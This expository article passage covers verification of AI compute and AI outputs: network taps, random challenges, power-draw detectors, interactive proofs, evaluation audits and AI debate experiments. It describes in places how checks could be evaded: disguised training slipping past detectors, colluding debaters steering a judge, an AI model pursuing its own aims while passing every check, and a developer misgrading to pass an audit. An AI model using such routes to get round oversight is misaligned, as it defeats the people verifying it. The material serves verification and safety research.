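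| Part | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | What data crossed the monitored cables, fixed so that nobody can change it later | What computation produced the data |
| Random challenges | That false declarations make up at most a small share | Whether any one unchecked declaration is true |
| Repeated computation | That the declared model and input give the recorded output | Whether the rules allow that use |
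| Screening of the content | Whether the use appears to be allowed | Errors of judgement |
| Guards, sensors and inspections | That data has no other way out of the building | Hardware in other buildings |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the taps in more detail. When the device needs a random number, each side commits to a number before both are revealed. The device then combines the two, so neither side controls the result. The researchers calculate that 3,200 random challenges would detect 0.1% misreporting with 96% probability, however much traffic the data centre handles. They have not yet tested the complete design on hardware.

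The taps could also sign the roots of Merkle mountain ranges, a kind of Merkle tree suited to records that keep growing. Cankaya suggests this to protect against someone dropping hashes before they reach the verifier.

### What the sampling rates mean in practice

Cankaya estimates how much computing power spot checks would need for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs (the chips that run most large AI models) that answers 17 billion requests a day. The estimate uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a computation gave a certain output without revealing its private inputs. These proofs might one day replace the isolated facility. An existing system needs about 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, so a hundred GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day.

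If no proof failed in a day, the verifier could rule out, with 95% confidence, a non-compliant share above 0.028%, even though it had checked only one request in 1.6 million. But 0.028% of 17 billion requests is nearly 5 million. That many violations may be tolerable if the rule covers ordinary chatbot misuse, but a single request for help with a biological weapon could be serious, and the sample would almost certainly miss it.

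Frequent checks are more likely to catch a violation the longer it continues. A forbidden use that makes up 0.001% of requests has only about a 10% chance of appearing in one day's 11,000 proofs, but about a 96% chance of appearing in a month's. An operator who stops after one day faces only the 10% chance of being caught, though the threat of a severe penalty may make even that risk unattractive.

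### Repeating a computation exactly

The challenge works best if an honest repetition always gives exactly the recorded output. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) addresses this for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. On Nvidia hardware, a repeated run can match the original bit for bit without slowing the original down, provided the software avoids one class of operations whose order varies from run to run. The operator has to record details such as the chip model, the exact weights, and how many requests the chip was processing together.

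A reader commenting on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* doubted that operators could keep results reproducible across all their software, since one unpredictable component would stop the results from matching. The reader added that this requirement would also burden permitted work and give companies a reason to move it to unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and the reader accepted the point for inference but not for training.

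Training is harder to check than inference because each step depends on all the earlier ones. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the MIRI design, explains that checking one output could require the whole data centre to repeat the work done since the last saved copy. It suggests that newer training methods might help because they let separate groups of machines work alone for long stretches, so an auditor could repeat the work of one group. Cankaya would start by checking inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

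Another objection is that checks can raise false alarms. Matching a hash is mechanical, but deciding whether a reply assists a forbidden project takes judgement, which the MIRI design would assign partly to AI inspectors. If these inspectors wrongly flagged 0.1% of permitted requests, 10,000 checks a day would produce about ten false alarms. If 0.03% of requests broke the rules and the inspectors caught every one in the sample, there would also be about three real alarms. The formula (1 − ε)ᵐ applies only if a single failed check proves the report false. When most failures are innocent, the verifier has to investigate each one or wait for a pattern. Commenters considered this the least developed part of the proposal. Cankaya acknowledges the problem and calls for an agreed procedure for investigating false alarms, and for tests to identify the typical ones.

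A commenter also pointed out that the threat model includes only human adversaries. If an operator follows every rule but its AI model pursues its own aims, the traffic will still match its hashes and the computation will still repeat correctly. The checks show that the declared model produced a reply, but not that the reply is honest.

### Watching the electricity

A continuous measurement could cover the time between spot checks. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested one on a single Nvidia H200 GPU. A probe clamped around a supply cable measured the current for 23.4 hours in all, while the chip was idle, serving requests or training a small model. In this scenario, the operator controls the software but can't touch the probe, so the current is a trusted signal.

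Kimpson's detector learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged anything else. It examined five seconds of current at a time and raised an alarm when three in five successive readings looked wrong. In a day-long test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The result depends on a complete and clean set of recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the detector raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, which made the mistake obvious. But if the recordings include forbidden work, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. The verifier therefore has to control what the chip runs during recording. Kimpson tested one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and did not test an operator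 who adapts to the detector.

In two other 2026 trials that Kimpson describes, researchers trained detectors on labelled examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector identified training with 97% accuracy on kinds of model absent from its examples, and Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98% across nine types of GPU. Detection fell sharply, to 43% in one case, when training was disguised in some ways that the examples didn't cover. If a detector is trained only on permitted work, its designers don't have to anticipate every disguise.

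The current reveals what kind of work a chip is doing, but not which model is running or what output it is producing, so it can't replace the challenges. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses a similar signal, a record of power use, to derive an upper limit on how much undeclared computation could have taken place.

### Hardware that nobody has declared

A random draw can select only items on the list it draws from. If the system keeps extra crates in a second building, weighing every crate in the first will not reveal them. Likewise, the taps, the challenges and the current probes apply only to data centres the verifier knows about. One commenter objected that the MIRI design needs at least a trusted way of tracking chips. Cankaya agreed, but considered the problem outside the paper's scope and more political than technical.

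Some methods can confirm where declared chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes measuring how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. Another method is physical inspection, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, judges that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years, with a serious effort that included installing special hardware and building a data centre that both sides have verified.

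None of this accounts for chips missing from the directory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) limits its survey of verification methods to specialised AI chips and leaves consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors to later research. Shavit notes that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and that governments may be unable to find them all. Because of these chips and less efficient consumer hardware, the system can reliably detect only training runs above a certain size, however many declared chips the inspectors examine.

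## Interactive proofs for a verifier who has seen little of the data

Spot checks usually miss a lone false entry in a list, because almost all the other entries they could sample are true. An *error-correcting code* turns each list into a longer text, so that two lists that differ in only one entry become texts that differ in most places.

### How encoding spreads a falsehood

The four crates weigh 100, 60, 40 and 90 kilograms. If all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 257, exactly one polynomial of degree at most 3 takes these values at the points 0, 1, 2 and 3. The encoded list consists of that polynomial's values at the 257 points from 0 to 256.

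A false list that gives the first crate as 50 kilograms has a different polynomial. The two polynomials agree at 1, 2 and 3, where the lists agree, and nowhere else, because two different polynomials of degree at most 3 can agree at no more than three points. A verifier who reads one random entry finds the error with probability 1/4 in the original list and 254/257 in the encoded list.

The same code works for the whole warehouse. If the encoded text has four times as many entries as the list, the encoded texts of two different lists agree in fewer than a quarter of their entries. Checking ten random entries therefore misses a false list with probability below (1/4)¹⁰, or 2⁻²⁰, even if only one crate's weight is wrong.

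This requires someone trustworthy to hold the true weights in encoded form, and each read then amounts to a polynomial fingerprint. If the system does the encoding, it can produce a valid encoding of a false list. An untrusted reporter's encoding is still useful for proving that a text meets a stated condition.

### Proofs that need only a few reads

Suppose some pairs of crates contain chemicals that react with each other. The owner has a list of these dangerous pairs, and the system claims that three rooms are enough to keep every such pair apart. The obvious proof is a room assignment for each crate. The owner could check whether a random dangerous pair shares a room, but if only one of a million pairs does, this check finds it with probability one in a million.

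By the *PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem*, the system can write its proof in a form that the owner can check with a few reads. This form is longer than the original by at most a polynomial factor. The owner tosses a number of coins proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size and reads a fixed number of bits, however many crates there are. If three rooms are enough, a correct proof in this form always passes. If they are not, any text fails with at least some fixed probability, which the owner can bring close to 1 by repeating the check.

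The text encodes the room assignment and includes further polynomials that record whether each pair is safe. The owner reads parts of the text to test whether it is close to a proper encoding and whether its parts are consistent with each other. A single clash makes the polynomials disagree in most places, so the system cannot confine it to a small part of the text.

Assigning crates to three rooms is the same problem as colouring a network with three colours, and mathematicians can translate any claim with a short, checkable proof into this form. The theorem therefore covers all such claims, including the claim that a mathematical statement has a formal proof of a given length.

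The PCP theorem dates from the early 1990s, and its original proof was long and difficult. Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem*, give the simplest known algebraic proof, building on simplifications from 2025 and earlier in 2026. The main obstacle had been testing whether a text is close to a proper encoding while reading only a constant number of bits, and they found a way to do this. The rest of the proof uses standard operations on polynomials and codes, and the verifier's full instructions fit on about a page.

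*Target-Dependent Local Verification* (Li, 2026) studies encodings of a record that let a verifier check any single bit of the record with a fixed number of reads, even if a small part of the encoding is corrupt. If the choice of tests reveals no more than a fixed fraction of the record, the encoding has to grow faster than the record. The encoding can be nearly as short as the record only if the choice of tests already carries almost all the information in the record.

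Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) note in *Delegating Computation* that the text also has to stay fixed once the questions begin. A Merkle tree can ensure this, but only if the prover cannot break the hash function. Interaction with the prover is another way, and it works even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

### The sum-check protocol on eight crates

Suppose workers fill the crates a little at a time. A sealed sensor reports each addition to the owner, such as "2 kilograms into crate 5", but the owner has no room to store a running weight for every crate. The owner later wants to know the sum of the squares of the weights, which shows how unevenly the load is spread. For a given total weight, this sum is higher when a few crates hold most of the load.

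The owner can't compute the sum of squares from the additions alone, because putting 2 kilograms into a crate raises it by 4 if the crate was empty and by 44 if the crate held 10 kilograms. The system can compute the answer, and the *sum-check protocol* lets the owner check it.

Before the filling starts, the owner secretly picks three random numbers. This example uses 3, 4 and 5 to keep the arithmetic easy. The three numbers determine a multiplier for each crate.

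| Crate | Final weight (kg) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −24 |
| 2 | 3 | 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 32 |
| 4 | 4 | −40 |
| 5 | 2 | 36 |
| 6 | 3 | −45 |
| 7 | 3 | −48 |
| 8 | 4 | 60 |

Each crate's multiplier is the product of three factors. The first is 3 if the crate is in the second half of the list and 1 − 3 if it is in the first half. The second is 4 if the crate is in the second pair of its half and 1 − 4 if it is in the first pair. The third is 5 if the crate is second in its pair and 1 − 5 if it is first. Crate 4 is second in the second pair of the first half, so its multiplier is (1 − 3) × 4 × 5 = −40.

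Whenever the sensor reports an addition, the owner multiplies the amount added by the crate's multiplier and adds the result to a running total. At the end the total is 3. The owner has stored only this total and the three random numbers.

The system now claims that the sum of squares is 68. To check this, the two sides repeatedly halve the table by *blending* its two halves. Blending the weights a and b with a number x gives a + x(b − a), which is a when x is 0 and b when x is 1. Blending crates 1 to 4 with crates 5 to 8 gives the four values 1 + x, 3, 2 + x and 4. The sum of their squares is 30 + 6x + 2x².

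In the first round, the system sends the values of this quadratic at 0, 1 and 2, which determine it. The value at 0 is the sum of squares for the first half of the table, and the value at 1 is the sum for the second half, so the owner checks that these two values add up to 68. The owner then reveals the first random number, 3, and calculates that the quadratic equals 66 there. The claim about eight weights has now become a claim that the squares of four blended weights add up to 66. The system knows that these weights are 4, 3, 5 and 4, but the owner doesn't.

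| Round | System sends | Owner checks | Random number revealed | New claim | Blended weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 38, 50 | 30 + 38 = 68 | 3 | 66 | 4, 3, 5, 4 |
| 2 | 25, 41, 61 | 25 + 41 = 66 | 4 | 113 | 8, 7 |
| 3 | 64, 49, 36 | 64 + 49 = 113 | 5 | 9 | 3 |

After three rounds, the claim is that the square of one blended weight is 9. The owner's running total gives that weight as 3, and 3 squared is 9, so the owner accepts.

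Suppose the system had claimed 70 instead. Its first two numbers would have to add up to 70, so it might send 32, 38 and 50. These determine the quadratic 32 + 3x + 3x², which agrees with the true one only at 1 and 2. At 3 it gives 68 instead of 66, so the system now has to defend a false claim about the four blended weights. It can get back to a true claim only if one of the owner's random numbers is a point where the false quadratic and the true one agree, and there are at most two such points in each round. Otherwise the claim is still false at the last step, where the owner detects this from the running total.

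In practice the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime p, and each random number can be any of the p remainders. With three rounds, the soundness error is at most 6/p. The system must send each message before it learns that round's random number. If it knew that the first number would be 3, it could send a false quadratic that matches the true one at 3 and answer truthfully from then on. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) contains a computer-checked proof of the protocol's security.

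### Scaling up to a million crates

Cormode, Thaler and Yi designed this version of the protocol for people who upload data to a cloud service without keeping a copy (*Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs*, 2011). Each round halves the table, so the warehouse's 2²⁰ weights need 20 rounds of three numbers each. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the soundness error is at most 40/p, or about 1 in 58 quadrillion.

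The system's 60 numbers take 3,660 bits, compared with 8,388,608 for the full list. The owner stores 20 random numbers and the running total, which take 1,281 bits together. Only the 61 bits of the running total come from the warehouse. These bits can support such a strong check because every addition to every crate affects them and the system can't predict them.

Cormode and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data. On one processor core, the verifier handled about 21 million additions a second, and the prover was about as fast. The verifier's memory and the proof each stayed under a kilobyte, even for gigabytes of data. When the researchers altered the prover's messages or the data behind them, the verifier rejected the proof every time.

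A similar running total lets the owner check the weight of any one crate, even one chosen after the filling is over. A fixed reading such as the total weight left a single crate's weight almost completely undetermined. The system states the weights of the crate and its neighbour, and the owner then reveals a random number for combining the two into one value. The system supplies the combined value of the next pair, the owner reveals another random number, and so on up a tree of 20 levels. The owner compares the value at the top with the running total. This resembles opening an entry in a Merkle tree, but it doesn't rely on a hash function.

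Each secret can be used for only one conversation, because the system knows the random numbers afterwards. An owner who expects to ask a hundred questions one after another must keep a hundred independent secrets from the start, which takes about 16 kilobytes. Cormode and colleagues note that several questions can share a secret if the two sides go through them in parallel, round by round.

### From sums to whole computations

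Goldwasser and colleagues extended the method to a wide class of computations. They describe a computation as a *circuit*, a stack of layers, each applying simple operations to the results of the layer below. The prover starts with a claim about the final output. Sum-check turns this into a claim about one random place in the encoding of the layer below. Repeating this step down the stack leaves only a claim about the encoded input. The verifier can check that claim by reading the whole input, or by using a running total it kept as the data passed.

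Communication grows with the number of layers but hardly at all with the total number of operations. The method therefore suits problems that many processors can solve quickly in parallel (the class *NC*), such as multiplying matrices or finding shortest routes. The prover also needs only a reasonable amount of time, whereas earlier general-purpose interactive proofs required an impractically powerful prover even for easy problems.

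Cormode and colleagues' protocol for the sum of squares needs much less communication than this general method. Its communication grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, while the general method's grows at least with the square of that logarithm.

### One long message or a conversation

A conversation of 20 rounds may be inconvenient, and the system might be able to send a single message instead. In *Annotations in Data Streams*, Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues (2012) studied a helper who can add notes to a stream of data but gets no replies. For the sum of squares of n entries, they showed that the length of the notes multiplied by the verifier's memory must be at least about n, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they gave protocols that come close to this limit.

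For the warehouse, the owner can arrange the crates in a 1,024-by-1,024 grid and secretly pick a random number. As the crates fill, the owner blends the rows into one by taking a weighted sum, with weights set by the secret number, and stores the 1,024 column totals. The system later sends a polynomial, described by 2,047 numbers, that should give the sum of squares for each row and for the blend that any chosen number would produce. The owner adds up the polynomial's values for the 1,024 real rows to get the answer, then checks that its value for the secret blend equals the sum of the squares of the stored totals.

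| | Numbers the owner stores | Numbers the system sends | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 1,025 | 2,047 | About 2.1 million |
| Conversation of 20 rounds | 21 | 60 | 1,260 |

A single message requires the owner to store more because the system never receives the secret number and so can't process the blended row, which the owner has to keep in full. In a conversation, the owner can reveal one random number at a time, and the system does the remaining work on the blended data.

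The conversation also took the prover less time. In Cormode and colleagues' tests with about 4 million entries, the prover needed minutes to prepare the single message but only 0.2 seconds for the conversation. Later protocols need fewer rounds. *Streaming Verification in Data Analysis* (2015) describes work that solved several problems in a constant number of rounds with logarithmic memory and communication.

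The timing of a claim can matter as much as interaction. Suppose the owner wants the median weight of crates that pass a checkpoint one by one. If the system announces the median before the first crate arrives, the owner only has to count how many crates are lighter and how many are heavier. Chakrabarti and colleagues proved that if the system instead sees the crates at the same time as the owner and can't reply to questions, the length of its message times the owner's memory must again be at least about the number of crates.

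### When the verifier can read only part of the data

All these protocols assume that the owner saw every addition, even if they remembered almost nothing. An owner who arrives after the crates are full has no running total and can only inspect a few crates, which gives the weaker guarantee of a spot check.

An *interactive proof of proximity* provides such a guarantee with a prover's help. The verifier usually accepts data that have a stated property if the prover is honest, and usually rejects data that are far from having it, whatever the prover does. *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)* (Goldreich, 2026) describes the simplest example, in which the prover sends the full data and the verifier spot-checks them. The verifier reads little of the data, but the prover's message is as long as the data.

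*Interactive proofs of proximity* (Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2013) gives a protocol for every property in NC that uses roughly √n reads and √n bits of communication. For n = 2²⁰, √n is 1,024. The exact bounds include extra factors that grow more slowly than n but can still be large, so √n shows roughly how the reads and communication grow, not how much of each a real check of a million crates would take.

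Goldreich explains the protocol in two stages. In the first, the prover and verifier run Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol many times in parallel. The verifier reads no data and ends up with many claims about the values of the encoded data at random places. It needs many claims because it can only test whether the data are close to some list that satisfies them, and so many lists are nearby that one would probably satisfy a single claim by luck. With enough claims, it is unlikely that any nearby list without the property satisfies them all.

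The second stage tests these claims. In a simple version, the data form a square grid:

1. The prover sends the encoded columns that contain the places in question, and the verifier checks that they match the claims.
2. The verifier picks some rows at random, multiplies each by a random number, and asks the prover for the sum of these rows.
3. The verifier checks that the combined row fits the columns, then spot-checks some of its entries by reading the matching entries in the data.

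If the data are far from satisfying the claims, the rows are on average far from fitting the columns. Combining the rows at random largely preserves this distance, so a spot check is likely to find a mismatch. The second stage takes about n^(3/4) reads and as much communication, which is about 32,768 of each when n = 2²⁰.

Rothblum and colleagues give a two-round protocol for the second-stage problem with this much reading and communication. Repeating the row-combining step on successively smaller tables reduces both to about √n but takes more rounds. They also proved that for some natural properties, the reads and communication in any two-round protocol must add up to at least about √n, and that for any fixed number of rounds, the sum must still grow as some power of n.

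In these general protocols, the number of reads multiplied by the communication is about n. Goldreich notes that, under reasonable cryptographic assumptions, no protocol can do much better for some properties in NC. Interaction reduced a similar product from about n to almost nothing for a verifier who had seen all the data. It can't do the same here because the verifier has no trusted value that depends on every entry. A secret number that does depend on every entry therefore constrains the report far more than the same number of bits read from a few crates.

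### Cheaper proofs for particular properties

Some properties have proofs that take much less work to check. Suppose the crates should carry the numbers 1 to 1,048,576, each exactly once, but 1% of the numbers are missing because 10,486 pairs of crates share a number. An owner working alone would have to find two crates with the same number in a random sample, and would need to sample about 17,700 crates for a 95% chance of success.

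The owner can pick a random number and ask the system which crate carries it. If the number is missing, the system has no crate to point to. Each challenge has a 1% chance of finding the fault, so 300 challenges find it about 95% of the time. The owner reads one label per challenge.

An honest system may have to search the whole warehouse to answer. In *Doubly Sub-Linear Interactive Proofs of Proximity*, Amir, Goldreich and Rothblum looked for protocols in which the honest prover also reads only part of the data. In their protocol for this problem, the owner picks a large random sample of crates and the system reports their numbers. The owner rejects the report if any number appears twice, and otherwise checks some of the reported numbers at random.

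Suppose the system reads the labels on a sample of 177,000 crates, ten times as many as the owner would need to read alone. The sample will contain about 300 pairs with the same number, so the system has to lie about at least one crate in each pair, or about 0.17% of the sample. If the owner checks about 1,800 of the crates, roughly a tenth as many as they would have read alone, they will catch at least one lie 95% of the time.

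The same approach works for estimating a proportion, such as the share of crates that contain glass. To estimate it to within ε, an owner working alone has to open a number of crates proportional to 1/ε². With a prover, the number is proportional to 1/ε. Amir and colleagues' honest prover needed about 1/ε³ reads, and they asked whether 1/ε² was possible. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) showed that it is, and proved that neither the owner nor the prover can use fewer reads by more than a constant factor.

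### Claims about trained models

Couteau and colleagues apply this result to AI evaluation. A model's developer claims that the model has some average quality, such as accuracy or harmlessness, and an auditor wants to confirm this without grading thousands of answers.

Suppose the developer claims that a model answers 60% of difficult questions correctly, but the true figure is 59%. An auditor working alone would need to grade more than 20,000 answers to tell the difference reliably. The auditor can instead draw 100,000 fresh questions, ask the developer to grade all the answers, and accept only if the reported score is within 0.3 percentage points of 60%, to allow for chance. The sample's true score will very probably be at most 59.3%, so the developer would have to misgrade at least 0.4% of the answers to pass. If the auditor regrades 750 answers at random, it has about a 95% chance of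 finding a misgraded one.

When questions come from real use, the auditor still needs about 1/g² fresh samples to detect a gap of g, unless the true share is close to 0 or 1. Couteau and colleagues proved that no conversation can avoid this requirement. If an agreed program generates the questions, both sides can run it with random numbers that neither controls, such as lottery results. The auditor then needs to generate only about 1/g questions. But a score on generated questions may not reflect how the model performs in real use.

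Graders may also disagree honestly. If the developer's and auditor's scores differ by κ on average, the usable gap in Couteau and colleagues' protocol shrinks from g to g − 2κ. When the auditor wants to detect a gap of 1 percentage point, an average disagreement of half a point removes the guarantee. With a gap of 10 points, a disagreement of 3 points leaves a usable gap of 4. The method therefore suits questions with clear answers better than judgements about safety or ethics, on which careful graders often differ.

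Other proofs concern how a model compares with its alternatives. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff started this work in 2021 under the name *PAC verification*, according to *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024). The prover trains a model and claims it is nearly the best of a given kind, such as nearly the best simple formula for predicting loan defaults. The verifier checks the claim with less data than it would need to train a model itself. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that this task is closely related to testing whether data come from a stated distribution.

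Herman and Rothblum studied proofs about distributions more generally. Couteau and colleagues report that Herman and Rothblum's 2024 work covers a large class of properties. They also report a 2025 result that if the honest prover, too, can draw only a small sample, useful proofs are impossible for many natural properties, such as whether all outcomes are equally likely. Couteau and colleagues avoid this limit by counting the work of grading separately from the work of sampling, since their method reduces only the grading.

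A model can also learn to prove individual answers. Suppose it outputs 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. It can also give the equations 212 = 4 × 53, 159 = 3 × 53, and 212 − 159 = 53. The first two show that 53 divides both numbers. The third shows that any common divisor must also divide 53, so none can be larger than 53.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum call a model *self-proving* if it can prove to a verifier that its answers are correct. A fixed verifier questions the model about each answer and rejects wrong answers with high probability, whatever the model says. The model can prove its correct answers only on average, so it may fail to prove some of them. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that both this method and PAC verification rely on hand-designed verifiers. Someone must therefore already know how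 to check answers to that kind of question.

### Claims that depend on human judgement

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers an AI system that writes a long legal contract, where only a human expert can say whether each passage is acceptable. The paper treats the expert as an *oracle*, a source that gives answers without revealing how it reached them. Sum-check needs the inner workings of each step expressed as polynomials, which an oracle doesn't supply.

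Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no interactive proof with a single prover can efficiently verify every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer, the verifier has to check them all. Debate avoids this obstacle by adding a second prover who argues against the first, but it relies on one of the two being truthful. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for cases where one prover is enough.

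Chen and colleagues' protocols work if the computation is *robust*, meaning its result stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a review combines 2,000 expert judgements, and its verdict would stay the same if up to 5% of them were wrong. The system commits to all the questions and answers with a Merkle tree and proves that the verdict follows from them. The verifier then opens a random sample of the answers and puts the same questions to the expert. If more than 5% of the answers are wrong, the verifier has at most about a 13% chance of missing every error with 40 questions, and about a 1% chance with 90. This version assumes that the system can't break the hash function. Chen and colleagues also give slower versions that don't need this assumption.

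Many important judgements are not robust. If one bad clause can ruin a contract, the verdict on the contract depends on every passage. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through repetition, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer. That would help little with the contract, because with five opinions on each of 2,000 passages, three false opinions out of 10,000 are enough to hide one bad clause.

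Their other protocol needs only one question to the oracle, but the oracle's answers must fit a low-degree polynomial. A database can meet this condition because anyone who holds it can encode it that way, but no such encoding is known for human judgement. With a database, the verifier then needs a trustworthy value at a random point in the encoding, much like the owner's running total.

Even these protocols require the verifier to have an exact description of the computation, including when it consults the expert and how it uses the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify tasks that people don't know how to describe this way. For example, a warehouse owner can ask for a proof that no crate weighs more than 200 kilograms, or that three rooms are enough to keep dangerous chemicals apart. To ask for a proof that the warehouse is safe, the owner would first have to define "safe"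 precisely enough for a procedure to decide it, and no protocol can check whether that definition is right.

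## Debate before a judge who sees a few pixels or quotations

Debate relies on a judge's own understanding instead of an exact procedure, and adds a second AI model to find fault with the first. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic game. Two models see a question, each gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and only that model wins.

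Suppose two models debate where the judge should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge prefers Bali. The first model points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each model picks the point most likely to win instead of listing everything that could matter, such as beaches and prices. The debate therefore follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments, but if both models argue as well as possible, its outcome is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues' argument depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as something to test in each setting.

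The debating models may have access to a long document or a large image that the judge has no time to examine. They can show the judge small parts of it, but debate works only if those parts are genuine. Two models can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. The revealed parts are therefore a trusted signal, and the debaters choose which parts to reveal.

### A dispute over the warehouse total

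Suppose the warehouse has no scale beneath it, and the owner has time to weigh only one crate. The system states the total weight of the crates. A rival system, which also knows every weight, says the total is wrong.

The system must now state the weight of each half of the warehouse. The owner checks that the two figures add up to the disputed total, and the rival picks the half whose weight it says is wrong. The system splits that half in two, and they continue until they disagree about one crate.

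For example, eight crates weigh 100, 60, 40, 90, 70, 120, 30 and 80 kilograms, or 590 in all. The system claims 640.

| Disputed claim | System's split | True weights | Rival disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates 1–8 weigh 640 kg | 290 and 350 | 290 and 300 | Crates 5–8 |
| Crates 5–8 weigh 350 kg | 190 and 160 | 190 and 110 | Crates 7–8 |
| Crates 7–8 weigh 160 kg | 80 and 80 | 30 and 80 | Crate 7 |

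The owner weighs crate 7, finds 30 kilograms instead of 80, and rejects the total.

Two true figures can't add up to a false total, so if the total is false, the rival always has a false half to dispute. If the total is true, the system can split it truthfully every time, and the dispute ends at a crate whose weight the system stated correctly. The full warehouse takes 20 rounds but only one weighing.

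That weighing gives the owner 8 trusted bits. The rival's 20 choices locate a single false entry, which spot checks would usually miss. The owner doesn't have to trust those choices, because a rival that disputes a true figure loses.

The system must commit to both figures before the rival chooses. Otherwise, it could wait for the rival to dispute crates 5–8, then give their true weight and move the extra 50 kilograms to the other half. The rival must also know the weights and try to win. If the two systems cooperate, the rival can steer the dispute to a crate whose reported weight is true, and the owner will accept a false total.

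Irving and colleagues describe the same kind of dispute over how many prime numbers lie below a very large number. The judge adds and subtracts the models' figures, then tests whether one number is prime. Two models can also settle the result of a long simulation by repeatedly disputing its state at the midpoint until they disagree about only one step. This works only if the simulation involves no chance.

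### A judge who sees six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They first trained a judge, an image-recognition network, to name a digit from a few of its inked pixels chosen at random. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

In the debate, two programs see the whole image. One argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing inked pixels, and the judge picks whichever of the two digits fits the revealed pixels better. Each program can choose which pixels to reveal but can't alter them. The programs use no language. Before each move, they search through thousands of possible continuations and use the judge to score the results.

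| | Six pixels | Four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| Debate, liar not committed to one digit | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| Debate, liar commits to a digit first | 88.9% | 85.2% |

Six pixels, with their positions and brightness, take at most about 106 bits. The whole image takes 6,272.

The last row can't be compared directly with the first, because the judge chooses between two digits instead of ten. In the middle row, the judge still chooses among all ten, and the liar wins if the judge names any wrong digit. The gains there, of 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four, come from letting opposing programs choose the pixels. The scoring in the last row is also strict, because the researchers played each image against all nine possible lies and counted a loss for the honest program if any succeeded.

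Commitment matters so much because a liar that has named its digit has to defend it against every pixel the honest program reveals, while an uncommitted liar can switch to whichever false digit looks plausible given the pixels revealed so far.

Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 could pass for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. Much of the ink in a 5 would also appear in an 8, so to refute the lie an honest program needs to show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. The rules let programs reveal only inked pixels, which Irving and colleagues think is probably why these lies worked. A rival can expose a falsehood only if the trusted signal can include the evidence against it.

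### How true evidence can mislead

A single advocate can mislead a judge without altering any evidence. Suppose the system claims that most crates weigh over 200 kilograms and chooses six for the owner to weigh, all of which do. If only 1% of the crates are that heavy, the system has more than 10,000 heavy ones to choose from. The chance that six crates drawn at random would all be that heavy is about one in a trillion, so an owner who mistakes the system's selection for a random sample will be almost certain of a false claim.

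A rival can present six light crates to show that the first six may not be typical. This doesn't settle whether most of the crates are heavy, because a warehouse could contain both sets either way. The rival does better to ask how many heavy crates are in each half of the warehouse. The dispute then narrows to one crate, as it did for the total.

Evidence can also constrain a debater even if no one reveals it. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each can reveal one pixel per debate. If one says a certain spot is the cat's green eye, the other can reveal a pixel there to prove that it isn't green. Declining amounts to admitting that the colour is right. Lying was extremely difficult in informal games between people who knew how to play, but the researchers left a formal test to others.

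### Quotations from a hidden story

Researchers next tried debates in ordinary language, with quotations in place of pixels. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Each question had one true and one false answer, and only the debaters could read the story. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted exact quotations, so the judge knew those words were in the story.

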